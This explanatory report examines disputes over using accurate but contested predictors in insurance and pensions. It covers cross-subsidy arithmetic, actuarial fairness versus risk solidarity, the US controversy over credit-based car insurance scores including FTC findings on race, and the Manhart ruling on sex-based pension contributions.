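# How societies decide whether accurate but contested predictors may be used

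## Whether a prediction is accurate and whether it may be used

Insurers, lenders, employers, police forces and courts use facts about people to predict what they will do or what they will cost. A car insurer may look at a driver's credit score, a pension scheme at a member's sex, a life insurer at a genetic test, and a police officer at a pedestrian's ethnicity. Such a fact is a predictive signal if it changes the estimated chance of an outcome such as an insurance claim or a new offence. Many people object to using certain signals even when those signals predict well, and legislatures, regulators, courts and professional bodies have had to decide which ones decision-makers may act on.

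Disputes over contested predictors tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether a signal is accurate, meaning that it improves prediction across a population, which statisticians can check. The second is whether it supports a permitted inference, meaning a conclusion about a person that a decision-maker may draw and act on for a given purpose. The answer to the second question can change with the purpose even when the statistics are the same. Few people mind if a doctor infers from a patient's age that a heart attack has become more likely and orders a test. More people would object if an employer drew the same inference and withdrew a job offer.

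### Two prices or one

Suppose a car insurer covers 1,000 drivers and finds a signal that splits them into two groups of 500. Claims average 400 a year per driver in one group and 600 in the other. If we ignore office costs and profit, the insurer can use the signal to charge drivers 400 or 600 depending on their group and collect 500,000, exactly enough to pay the claims. If a rule bans using the signal and the insurer cannot otherwise tell the drivers apart, it has to charge everyone 500 to collect the same sum.

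| Group | Predicted cost | Price with the signal | Price without it | Paid above or below predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lower-cost drivers | 400 | 400 | 500 | +100 |
| 500 higher-cost drivers | 600 | 600 | 500 | −100 |

Nobody's predicted cost has changed, but the first group now pays 100 more per person and the second pays 100 less, which transfers 50,000 a year between them. This transfer from people with low predicted costs to people with high ones, when both pay the same price, is called a cross-subsidy. The amount per person is the same for both groups only because they are equal in size. With 900 low-cost drivers and 100 high-cost ones, the single price would be 420, so each low-cost driver would pay 20 more and each high-cost driver 180 less, which might change the politics. The arithmetic also assumes that everybody keeps buying the same cover. That may not hold if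 there is adverse selection, in which high-risk people buy more insurance because the insurer cannot set prices using what they know about their own risk.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, express the two tariffs as averages. Let Y be a driver's claims for the year, X the facts nobody objects to, such as mileage, and D the contested signal. The price with the signal is E[Y | X, D], the average claims of drivers who share both X and D. The price without it is E[Y | X], the average for drivers who share X alone. Prices can also be set between these two. The paper's measure, α, is the minimum allowed ratio of the lowest to the highest premium among drivers with the same X. In the example, the premiums are 400 and 600, a ratio of about 0.67. If a regulator required a ratio of at least 0.8, prices of roughly 444 and 556 would meet it, and the cross-subsidy would shrink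 to 44 a head.

The transfers can be harder to foresee in real tariffs. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared ordinary pricing models with fairness-adjusted ones on motor-insurance data. In one dataset, young women ended up paying more than their predicted cost and young men less, probably because the women in that dataset included many older, costlier drivers who raised women's average.

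### Group accuracy and the individual driver

The 600 in the example is an average, and hardly any driver will cost the insurer that amount. If every claim costs 4,000 and nobody claims twice in a year, 75 of the 500 drivers in the higher-cost group make a claim, as do 50 of the 500 in the lower-cost group. The insurer's forecast for each group is exactly right, yet 85 percent of the drivers who pay the higher price cost it nothing that year, and 50 of those who pay the lower price cost it 4,000 each. These individual outcomes don't make the signal inaccurate, because the forecast was only that 15 in 100 drivers in one group and 10 in 100 in the other would make a claim.

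One of the 425 might still complain that the prediction was wrong about her. If she means that she did not crash, the insurer can reply that it gave her an 85 percent chance of not crashing. If she means that her own risk was below 15 percent from the start, that is much harder to check. Baumann and Loi (2023) point out in *Fairness and Risk* that nobody can measure one person's risk. An insurer observes her claims, which depend partly on luck, and can estimate her risk only by treating her as a member of some class of people. She belongs to many classes. If half of the higher-cost group drive little and cost 450 a year, and the other half drive a lot and cost 750, then 600 is the right estimate for her as a member of the whole group and 450 is right for her as a low-mileage member. Taking night driving into account would change the estimate again. Philosophers call this the reference-class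 problem. More data narrows the class but still does not measure her individual risk.

An insurer can test whether its prices match claims as well in one group as in another. Baumann and Loi recommend a criterion called sufficiency: among people who pay the same premium, average claims should be the same for, say, men and women. If both paid 600, but men's claims averaged 600 and women's averaged 500, the women could rightly complain that their premium was inaccurate. A tariff that meets the criterion gives neither group grounds for that complaint. Baumann and Loi recommend sufficiency only for private insurance in which low-risk customers owe high-risk ones no subsidy, and disputes are often about whether they do owe one.

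### Actuarial fairness and the sharing of misfortune

The usual defence of charging 400 and 600 is actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay in proportion to the cost predicted for people like them. Baumann and Loi trace the modern notion to the economist Kenneth Arrow and explain it as a fair exchange, in which the customer's premium equals the expected loss the insurer takes on. Heras, Pradier and Teira, in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, trace the idea much further back, to Aristotle's account of justice in exchange, which sixteenth-century writers formalised. On either account, people with the same risk should pay the same price.

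The principle shapes what "discrimination" means in American insurance law. Almost every state forbids rates that are "inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory", according to the *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' body. Under the NAIC's model law, rates are unfairly discriminatory if price differences fail to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. By that definition, the two prices of 400 and 600 are acceptable, but the single price of 500 needs to be justified.

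Consumer advocates, as well as insurers, appeal to actuarial fairness. The white paper dealt with price optimization, in which companies adjust prices to what customers will tolerate. The Consumer Federation of America attacked the practice because two drivers with the same risk could pay different amounts. Defenders of risk-based pricing also argue from incentives. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz observe in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* that customers will take more care if care lowers their premium. That argument is strong for speeding tickets and weak for anything a driver cannot change.

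The English Parliament described the purpose of insurance differently in a 1601 Act, *Commissions awarded to hear and determine Policies of Assurances made among Merchants*. It praised marine insurance because when a ship sank "the Loss lighteth rather easily upon many than heavily upon few". People who object to risk-based prices today often argue similarly that insurance exists to share misfortune and that sorting people finely by risk defeats this purpose.

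The appeal is weaker than it sounds, at least as history, because the same Act left premiums to whatever rates the two sides could agree and did not require merchants with sound ships to subsidise merchants with leaky ones. Baumann and Loi distinguish two kinds of solidarity. In chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of whoever turns out unlucky. In risk solidarity, people with low risks also help to pay for people with high ones. Drivers who pay 400 and 600 already practise chance solidarity, since the 450 claim-free drivers in the cheaper group pay for the 50 who crashed. The single price adds risk solidarity. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) gives car insurance as the standard example of chance solidarity and describes risk solidarity as often found in health insurance.

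Risk solidarity exists outside health care, too. Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2025), in *That's Not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance*, cite the Swiss cantonal system, in which homeowners pay a flat rate for disaster cover regardless of their exposure. They also describe the standing objections to both flat and risk-based pricing. Flat rates give people less reason to reduce their own risk, and low-risk households may resent the bill. Risk-based prices fall hardest on people such as owners of old houses on flood plains, who may have no money to rebuild or move. A single subdivision of Minnesota Statutes includes both approaches. Under it, a rate discriminates unfairly if it clearly fails to reflect differences in expected losses, but not if it attempts to spread risk broadly among the members of a group policy.

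How much an insurer knows has some influence on which idea prevails. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of historical work links the broad pooling of the industrial era to people facing unknown adversity as equals, and the finer classes of the twentieth century to better data and calculation. An insurer that cannot tell its drivers apart charges them all 500 and does not have to justify treating them alike. Once it can tell them apart, it must justify either still charging everyone 500 or charging some drivers 400 and others 600.

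### Challenging beliefs and challenging norms

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats a decision as the product of the decision-maker's norms and beliefs, which gives a way to sort complaints about algorithmic decisions. The norms are what the decision-maker is trying to determine, such as whether an applicant will repay, and how much risk of error it will accept. The beliefs come from a statistical model and the facts on file. A rejected applicant can challenge the beliefs by showing that the file is wrong, that equally good models disagree about her, or that some fact the model left out would reverse the result. If she succeeds, the lender should change its mind by its own standards. A challenge to the norms doesn't give the decision-maker that reason to change its mind. The paper's example is a student who says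 that a school should not penalise the use of generative AI in exams at all, an objection that proof of the student's own use would not answer.

A driver quoted 600 can object in two ways. She can dispute the prediction's accuracy, saying that the insurer has confused her with another driver of the same name, or that the gap of 200 between the two groups' average costs came from a small, unrepresentative sample. Or she can accept both averages, agree that she belongs to the higher-cost group, and still say that the insurer should not use this signal to set her price.

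More data can settle a dispute about beliefs because both sides agree on what would answer it. Another ten years of claims will show whether there is a gap of about 200. In a dispute about norms, both sides already accept the figures of 400 and 600, and more claims only make them more precise. An insurer computes both E[Y | X, D] and E[Y | X] from the same records, and even perfect knowledge of these two prices would not settle which one to charge. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) takes the correct risk price of every policyholder as given and proves that the conflict remains. If most of the drivers in the 600 group are men, no insurer can charge everyone the risk price and also have price classes with the same mix of men and women. The paper's mathematics shows what each compromise gives up, but someone still has to choose among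 them.

Surveys suggest that ordinary people also separate whether a prediction is accurate from whether it may be used. In the Insurance Research Council's *IRC Survey Finds Support for the Use of Insurance Rating Factors*, 85 percent of Americans called it fair to price car insurance on past traffic violations, compared with 42 percent for gender and 41 percent for marital status, as the trade magazine Carrier Management (2023) reported. These figures are limited evidence, since some respondents may simply have doubted that marital status predicts anything. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) addressed that doubt by telling a nationally representative sample that the data did predict insurance claims or loan defaults. Her respondents still drew strong moral distinctions among types of data. In their written answers, they asked whether a fact had any logical connection with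 the outcome and whether a category grouped together people who were morally different. For example, frequent changes of address may go with more claims, but a person may move because life is falling apart or because of a promotion.

Evidence can matter to an argument about norms, because some objections rest on a factual premise. A person who dislikes the address signal because nobody can explain it might accept it if researchers traced the mechanism. Someone who objects to using a trait because they think drivers cannot change it might learn that drivers can. The effect of a ban on prices is also a factual question. But better prediction can start a dispute. Chalkias and colleagues spent four years studying a national home-insurance pool that they call Fair Inc. Government and industry had set it up because extreme weather was raising losses and because insurers had become good at identifying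 high-risk homes, whose owners could then no longer afford cover. The pool uses a cross-subsidy, in which a small levy on all policyholders holds down premiums for the homes most at risk.

This report covers disputes in which the main parties accept that a signal predicts but disagree about whether it may be used. Some of these disputes began over statistics and continued after the statistical question was settled. The report excludes complaints about signals that don't predict, files that contain the wrong person's record, and models that fit one group badly. Those complaints are serious, but better evidence can in principle resolve them. When a signal works and people still object to it, rule-makers have sometimes banned it, either outright or with exceptions for particular products or purposes. In other cases they have limited its weight in a decision or had decision-makers replace it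 with a signal that fewer people contest.

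## Why accurate credit scores were challenged in car insurance

American car insurers began using credit records to set prices in the early 1990s. Within a few years, most people in the debate accepted that the records predicted claims, yet regulators and legislators continued to challenge their use for decades. In her *American Sociological Review* article *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) counts at least 17 full-scale state investigations, five congressional hearings, four reviews by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) and dozens of state laws. This opposition might seem surprising, because state law already treats a car insurance price as fair if it matches expected cost.

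A credit-based insurance score summarizes a person's borrowing history as a number. It usually draws on late payments, bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the age and type of their accounts. Banks use a similar score to predict whether a customer will repay a loan, but insurers use theirs to predict claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium on time.

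The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the US consumer-protection agency, explains how companies build these scores. A developer compares customers' credit files at the start of old policies with the claims that followed. Most developers use the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. Suppose drivers with several late payments and drivers with none all pay 500 a year, based on their ages and driving records. If claims average 400 in the first group and 300 in the second, the loss ratios are 0.8 and 0.6. Because the premium already reflects age and driving record, the gap shows what credit history adds to those factors.

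### From the first hearing to general agreement

Insurers had long checked for bankruptcies before selling home insurance. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO scores that lenders use, released its first modern insurance score for home policies in 1993 and one for car policies in 1995. Kiviat dates the start for cars a little earlier and includes a handful of large insurers, such as Allstate and Progressive, that developed their own methods. Competition spread the practice, as Progressive used better predictions to find low-risk drivers whom its rivals were overcharging and won some of them over with lower prices. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers all used credit scores.

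State regulators learned that insurers were using credit scores from the pricing plans insurers have to file and from customers whose premiums had jumped, sometimes to double or more. These customers knew what to complain about because federal law eventually required companies to tell people when a credit record had counted against them. Kiviat thinks these disclosures mattered a great deal, since in most industries nobody outside the company would have known.

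The NAIC held its first hearing on insurers' use of credit history in 1995. A lawyer from Texas's Office of Public Insurance Counsel testified that he knew of no convincing study connecting credit history with insurance losses. The two sides were still arguing about accuracy, and evidence could have settled the dispute quickly if the companies had not treated their scoring models as trade secrets. Over the next few years, regulators, insurers and scoring companies met and reviewed statistical studies, including one that Fair Isaac had commissioned, and most regulators became convinced that credit history was connected with losses.

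Several studies found that drivers with poor credit cost car insurers more. In 2000 James Monaghan, an actuary at MetLife, found that customers with the worst credit records often had loss ratios about 50 percent higher than those with the best. Researchers at the University of Texas and the Texas Department of Insurance found the same pattern in data from several companies. The Federal Trade Commission then analysed policies from five insurers that together had 27 percent of the market in 2000. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much for the tenth of drivers with the lowest scores as for the tenth with the highest, and 1.7 times as much after the commission adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors. Even so, the lowest-scoring group made only 12 collision claims per 100 cars in a year.

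### Careless drivers or poor ones

Kiviat asked what people still disagreed about once they agreed on the statistics. She studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from debates that began in the early 1990s. This material included NAIC minutes and testimony, the five congressional hearings, and hearings in Florida, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin. She also interviewed state legislators who worked on a model law. She wrote memos on the arguments as they emerged, then used software to tag who made each argument and to look for explanations she had missed. Nearly all this material records what people chose to say in public, so, as she acknowledges, it is weaker evidence of their motives than of their arguments.

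She found that policymakers cared about actuarial fairness but also applied a standard of deservingness, by which people should bear a cost only for conduct that others can blame them for. A correlation isn't enough to apply that standard, so regulators kept asking why low scorers made more claims and why people had low scores in the first place.

The industry offered an explanation for why credit scores predict claims, though it maintained that the reason didn't matter. Fair Isaac told an Iowa investigation that people with good credit habits tend to be careful in general, including when they drive and maintain their cars and homes. An insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who are irresponsible about debts are probably the same people who run stop signs. If that is right, low scorers pay more because of how they behave, and a legislator who thinks people should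 be charged what they deserve has no reason to object.

Other policymakers noticed that the industry said credit scores predicted claims, but never said they predicted accidents. At a House hearing in 2010, Congressman Al Green of Texas repeatedly asked whether a credit score could predict accidents, until one witness conceded that he had seen no study showing it. The difference matters because people don't report every accident. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, argued in 2009 that better-off drivers choose high deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and pay for losses of a few hundred dollars themselves, while someone on the minimum wage has to file a claim. On this account, low income causes both the low score and the extra claims.

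Suppose that two groups of 100 drivers, one rich and one poor, drive equally well. Each group has ten accidents in a year, four of them minor. The rich drivers pay for their minor accidents themselves and make six claims, while the poor drivers claim for all ten. The insurer would be right to predict higher costs from the poor group, which makes about 1.7 times as many claims, and actuarial fairness would allow it to charge them more. But by the standard of deservingness, it would be charging people for being short of money.

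The evidence suggests that Bradford's explanation can't account for most of the gap. If a minor accident costs 500 and a serious one 5,000, the average claim in the example is 5,000 for the rich drivers and 3,200 for the poor ones. So if the explanation did account for most of the gap, low scorers' claims would be noticeably smaller. The Federal Trade Commission found that average claim size hardly varied with the score, except in cover for theft, hail and similar losses, possibly because low scorers are more often victims of car theft. Besides, the ratio of 1.7 was for damage to other people's property, and the owner of the other car usually has some say in whether anyone claims.

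The evidence for the carelessness explanation was also weak. The commission cited psychological studies of risk-taking with money and studies of risk-taking at the wheel, but the two sets of studies involved different people. With its own data, it could test only the explanation that people with low scores spend less on maintaining their cars. If neglected repairs were the main cause, scores should predict much less well for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. Among drivers of the oldest cars, those with the lowest scores cost 1.81 times as much as those with the highest. Among drivers of the newest cars, the ratio was 1.68, so maintenance might explain a little of the relationship, but not much. Low scorers might also share cars and drive them further, or be distracted by money worries. The commission concluded that it could not tell which of these explanations, if any,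 was correct.

Policymakers were no better informed about why people had low scores. In the hearings they accepted late payments and bankruptcies as reasonable to count, but objected when a low score seemed to come from illness, divorce or redundancy. They also objected to penalties for gaps a lender had left in a customer's file. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, some banks cut customers' credit limits, which lowered scores because the same debt took up more of the limit. Fair Isaac's head of insurance scores replied that cardholders could still control their balances. David Woodward, a Michigan legislator, brought up his grandparents, who had paid cash for everything and so had little credit history. They could have taken out a credit card, but Woodward thought it absurd to charge them more for staying out of debt.

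### Whether any rating factor has a known cause

Insurers thought it unfair to single out credit scores for questions about causes. When the NAIC added a passage on causal relationships to a draft white paper in 1996, trade groups called it a "radical departure", and the American Insurance Association withdrew its support. An Allstate attorney told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the score's predictive power, not on any explanation for it. Michael Miller, an actuary who had co-written an industry-funded study of credit scores, made the fullest argument at a Florida hearing in 2009. He said that neither past accidents nor speeding tickets cause future accidents, and that every factor insurers use would fail if they had to prove why it correlates with claims.

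Miller was probably right about proof, but Kiviat points out that most of the policymakers weren't asking for it. They asked whether credit scores were "relevant" or "logical", or matched "common sense", and a plausible explanation would have satisfied many of them. Most people can think of one for speeding tickets, because someone who has driven dangerously may well do so again. Regulators have also barely questioned devices that record how a person drives. For credit scores, people can think of several explanations, which differ on who is to blame.

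Kiviat's later survey can help test Miller's reply, because Kiviat told respondents that each type of data was predictive but gave no proof of why. In February 2019 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,095 American adults how fair it was for a car insurer to use 16 types of data and for a lender to use 16, on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). If people objected to credit scores only because nobody had established a cause, they should have objected to speeding tickets just as much. But 75 percent called it somewhat or very fair for a car insurer to use tickets, and only 36 percent said the same of credit scores. The average ratings in Kiviat's supplement for some of the data types show how much the answers also depended on who was using the data.

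| Type of data | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex or gender | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Approval rates for credit scores and speeding tickets nearly swap between car insurance and lending. For lenders, 68 percent of respondents approved of using credit scores and 33 percent approved of using tickets. In car insurance, respondents rated grocery purchases slightly below race, so they did not simply prefer facts about conduct to facts about birth. They also rated income below credit scores, so an insurer whose score turned out to measure mainly income would struggle to defend it to them.

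Kiviat asked 182 of the respondents to explain their answers about credit scores in car insurance. One who approved reasoned that a responsible borrower is likely to be a responsible driver, as the industry had been telling legislators. Another objected that a missed card payment, or even a foreclosure, had no effect on how safely they drove.

Miller's reply is true, but it answers a demand that few people were making. It does show a weakness in the more common demand for a plausible explanation, since such explanations are easy to find and may be false. The explanations based on carelessness and low income both sounded reasonable to the people who gave them, but nobody had properly tested either. A regulator who allows only predictors with a respectable explanation may end up favouring those that fit popular beliefs about good and bad people.

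### What the Federal Trade Commission found about race

In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to study the use of credit scores in car insurance, partly because of concern that the scores raised prices for minorities. The commission found that 26 percent of African Americans in its data were in the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers and 3 percent were in the highest-scoring tenth. For Hispanics the figures were 19 and 5 percent. Non-Hispanic whites and Asians were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores. The commission then estimated each driver's expected claims with and without the credit score. Including the score raised average expected claims by 10 percent for African Americans and 4.2 percent for Hispanics, and lowered them by 1.6 percent for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9 percent for Asians.

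A score could have this effect in two ways. It might measure something that is associated with higher claims among drivers of every race but is more common in some groups. Or it might work partly as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Insurers leave race out of their models, so if average claims differ between racial groups for other reasons, a model may attribute some of that difference to the credit score.

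To separate the two, the commission added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model, so that the score's estimated effect would no longer include differences between those groups. It then recalculated everybody's expected claims using the corrected effect. The increase for African Americans fell from 10 percent to 8.9 percent, and for Hispanics from 4.2 percent to 3.5 percent, so by this test there was a small proxy effect. Scores also predicted claims within each group, which they could not have done if they were only a stand-in for race.

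The commission also tried to build a score that predicted claims equally well but had smaller racial gaps. One version controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, and another used data only on non-Hispanic white customers. Both predicted claims about as well as the commission's ordinary model but left the score gaps for African American and Hispanic drivers almost unchanged. After trying several approaches, the commission reported that no readily available model would narrow the gaps and still predict as well.

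Four of the five commissioners approved the report. The fifth, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she doubted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to insideARM, a news service for the debt-collection industry. Other critics objected to the use of credit scores whether or not the analysis was accurate. In *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007), published the same day as the study, Consumer Reports complained that insurers could penalise "consumers with spotless driving records" for their credit.

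People who believed in actuarial fairness felt vindicated by the findings, because the score predicted claims in every group. Kiviat found that other regulators and legislators wanted to know why minorities had lower scores. If the reasons included exclusion from ordinary banks, predatory lending and segregated housing, then minority drivers were being charged more because of what others had done to them. The commission's proxy test doesn't address this objection, because it checks only whether the score predicts claims independently of race, and a score can do that while still reflecting the effects of past discrimination.

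### Exceptions for misfortune and good sense

State legislators mostly responded by letting insurers keep using the scores but changing what could count against a driver. The main text is the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers that drafts bills for states to copy. NCOIL first adopted the Act in November 2002, and by Kiviat's count 29 states have taken it up in whole or in part. Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) described it as an industry-backed middle course between an outright ban and almost unrestricted use.

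Its best-known provision covers "extraordinary life circumstances". A driver can ask for an exception if one of these events has directly affected their credit record:

- a catastrophe declared by the federal or a state government
- serious illness or injury, their own or a close relative's
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an interruption in alimony or support payments
- identity theft
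- involuntary loss of a job for three months or more
- military deployment overseas

The insurer may add other events. Lawmakers first wrote the provision in 2006 as a drafting note that allowed insurers to make such exceptions, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Puts Extraordinary Event in Credit Model* (2006). In July 2009, during the economic crisis, they moved it into the body of the Act and required insurers to make the exceptions, PropertyCasualty360 reported at the time.

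Other provisions deal with particular entries in the credit file. A lender's check on a file, called an inquiry, can lower a score because a series of them may mean that someone is desperate for credit, but it may also mean that someone is comparing mortgages. Under the Act, insurers must count mortgage inquiries made within 30 days of one another as one, and the same rule applies to inquiries from car lenders. They must ignore inquiries that the consumer didn't initiate, such as those from banks looking for people to send offers to, and debts in collection that carry a medical code. They cannot penalise a driver merely for having no credit card, and if they can't calculate a score, they generally have to treat the driver as neutral or leave credit out.

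Kiviat calls this "de-commensuration". A score reduces different histories to one number, and the legislators separated those histories again where they thought the score had grouped blameless people with blameworthy ones. They excused some circumstances because people could not control them, but they also excused choices they considered reasonable or even admirable, such as divorcing, joining the army, and shopping around for a mortgage.

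The provisions differ in how much the driver has to do. The rules on inquiries and medical debts apply to every score, whether or not the driver has heard of them. To get the life-event exception, a driver must request it in writing. The insurer may require documents and proof that the event affected the credit record, and may require the request within 60 days of the application or renewal. Someone going through a divorce or a serious illness may not make the request. Insurers must tell drivers that exceptions exist, but the Act gives drivers no new right to sue if an insurer refuses one.

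Exceptions of this kind also do little for people whose low scores have no single cause. Someone made redundant can provide a letter from their employer, but someone who grew up where no bank would lend has no comparable document. NCOIL's members discussed how scoring raised prices for minorities and people on low incomes, and decided not to deal with it in the Act. The Act does forbid scores calculated from income, ethnic group or address, among other things. Kiviat regards bans on using race and income in the models as essentially symbolic, because insurers said they didn't collect such information anyway.

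### Why so few states banned the scores

Legislators, mostly Democrats, proposed outright bans on insurers' use of credit scores dozens of times. Kiviat found only two bans that passed after extended legislative debate, one on car insurance in Massachusetts and one on home insurance in Maryland. A few states blocked the practice in other ways, such as California's control of rates.

The closest thing to a test of public opinion was a 2006 ballot measure in Oregon to ban insurers' use of credit scores. Polls showed it was likely to pass, but it failed after the insurance industry spent $5 million on messages in favour of credit scoring. Kiviat reports that when the industry fought proposed bans, it could turn public opinion by arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit.

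Estimates from the Federal Trade Commission supported that argument. The commission estimated that scoring would lower premiums for 59 percent of drivers, by a median of 13 percent, and raise them for 41 percent, by a median of 16 percent. Under a ban, a driver who had received the 13 percent discount would pay about 15 percent more, while one who had been paying 16 percent extra would pay about 14 percent less. The estimates came from predicted claims rather than actual bills, and the commission thought they probably overstated the effect of scoring up to then, but campaigners for a ban would still have faced the problem that it would raise premiums for most drivers.

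Kiviat's survey may overstate support for a ban because respondents judged whether using the data was fair without hearing how it would change anyone's price. In Oregon, the industry made sure voters heard about those price effects.

Supporters of bans had no good reply based on deservingness. They had argued that many people with low scores had done nothing wrong, which most people could accept. To justify taking away the discount for high scores, they would also have had to argue that many people who received it had done nothing to earn it, and had perhaps been lucky in their health or their parents. Kiviat calls this a political nonstarter. They could instead have defended the cross-subsidy openly, by arguing that drivers should share one another's risks whatever their credit. But they still talked about individuals who had been misjudged because of their scores, and exceptions can deal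 with at least some of those cases without a ban.

There was less evidence for fears that a ban on scores would harm the insurance market. Each state runs a scheme for drivers whom no private company will insure. If scores made insurers more willing to accept risky customers, these schemes should have shrunk faster where scores were legal. The Federal Trade Commission found that the schemes' share of the market changed in nearly the same way in states that allowed scores and states that didn't. It also looked for signs that scores reduced adverse selection and found none. There was some sign that uninsured driving had increased where scores were legal, perhaps because they had priced some people out. The commission advised caution about that result because the comparison group had only four states.

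### The dispute moves to home insurance

NCOIL readopted its Model Act on 15 November 2025, according to its record of the text. By the following summer, members of Congress had turned to home insurers. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators wrote to six companies in August 2026 to challenge their use of credit-based scores. Davidson (2026) reported in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers’ use of credit scores* that House and Senate Democrats wanted more data on how home insurers calculate prices and linked their questions to climate change.

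The correlation may be even stronger for homes than for cars. In Monaghan's study from 2000, home-insurance customers with the worst credit records often had loss ratios more than 90 percent higher than those with the best. But the usual explanation is harder to apply to homes. A careless owner might neglect the roof, and a poor one might claim for damage that a richer neighbour would pay to repair, but neither affects where a hurricane comes ashore.

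## Sex in pensions and insurance, and the claim to be judged as an individual

In 1980 an American woman of 65 could expect to live another 18.4 years and a man another 14.0. A pension that pays a fixed sum every month until death therefore costs more to provide for the average woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to cover the difference by making women contribute 14.84 percent more from their pay to the pension fund than comparable men. It had about 2,000 female employees and 10,000 male ones.

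If all 12,000 earned the same and each man paid in 100 a month, each woman would pay 114.84. A single rate of 102.47 would raise the same total. Every man would then pay about 2.5 percent more and every woman about 11 percent less. The increase for men is smaller because five men would share the cost of each woman's longer retirement.

The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them on 25 April 1978 in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart*.

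### Why a true generalisation was not enough

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that women live longer. But Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of sex, and he read this as protecting each woman rather than women as a group. If a job requires height, he wrote, an employer may not refuse a tall woman because women are too short on average. "Even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying someone it does not fit.

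Many of the Department's women would die sooner than the average man. They had taken home less pay because of their sex and would get nothing back for it in retirement. A federal court in Oregon had found in 1975 that only 16 percent of women outlive their male counterparts, which suggests that a fairly small share of women accounted for the gap between the averages.

The Department argued that it had charged for longevity, not for sex, and federal equal-pay law allows differences in pay based on a factor other than sex. Stevens replied that many things affect how long a person lives and that the Department had looked at only one of them. The Department also argued that without the surcharge men would subsidise women. Stevens agreed, but pointed out that better risks subsidise worse ones in every group scheme. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers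 for the pensions of married ones.

That reply shows that a cross-subsidy between men and women would not be unusual in a pension fund, but it doesn't show that the fund must have one. Stevens relied on Congress for that requirement. He observed that an actuary could also find differences in life expectancy between races or national origins, and that Congress had put sex on the same list of forbidden classifications. He left it to the legislature to decide whether the result was fair to men as a class.

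The Court limited the ruling in two ways. It refused to order refunds, because pension managers might reasonably have thought the practice lawful and because sudden liabilities could ruin a fund. It also said that an employer could set aside equal contributions for everyone and let each retiree use the money to buy the largest pension available on the open market. Insurers in that market took sex into account in their prices, so a woman could still receive a smaller monthly pension than a male colleague, as long as her employer had not arranged it.

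### Nobody can test for a date of death

Chief Justice Warren Burger, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, dissented. He thought the comparison with hiring failed because an applicant who is told that women are too weak for heavy labour can show she is strong enough by lifting the load, but a 40-year-old employee cannot prove that she will die at 70. Facts about longevity, Burger wrote, "cannot be disproved until long after planning, funding, and operating the program". Since a pension fund cannot know how long each person will live, in his view it treats people as individually as it can when it applies the most reliable statistics available. He reasoned that many causes of long life differ between men and women, and that sex was the one objective fact that reflected them all. He also found the open-market exception anomalous, since it sent women to insurers who could use 135 years of mortality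 records against them.

Justice Harry Blackmun voted for the women but doubted much of the reasoning. He wrote that an employer can test applicants before hiring them but cannot find out when each of them will die, and he thought it unrealistic to require individual analysis in what was basically insurance. He also called life expectancy "nonstigmatizing". Expecting a woman to live to 85 doesn't insult her the way assuming she can't do arithmetic does. Blackmun found the ruling hard to reconcile with a 1976 decision in which the Court had let an employer exclude pregnancy from its disability plan. Congress removed that difficulty later in 1978 by overturning the pregnancy decision, although it expected the change to cost employers about $200 million.

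Stevens answered the point about prediction by saying that employers make many decisions about people whose performance they can't foresee, and still may not use forbidden classifications to guess. Justice Thurgood Marshall developed this answer five years later, writing that some jobs require skills that no test can identify, but that an employer still could not use race as a substitute for a test, however well race correlated with those skills.

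Marshall was right about the law, but his argument is about which facts an employer may use to make predictions. Burger could have accepted all of it for race and still maintained that the pension fund had treated women as individuals. The ruling covered only the classifications listed in Title VII, and pension providers went on grouping people by age. It therefore did not have the effect that a speaker at a Society of Actuaries meeting had warned of while the Court was considering the case, which was that an individual standard might "prohibit grouping and hence any insurance".

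### Equal contributions and unequal pensions

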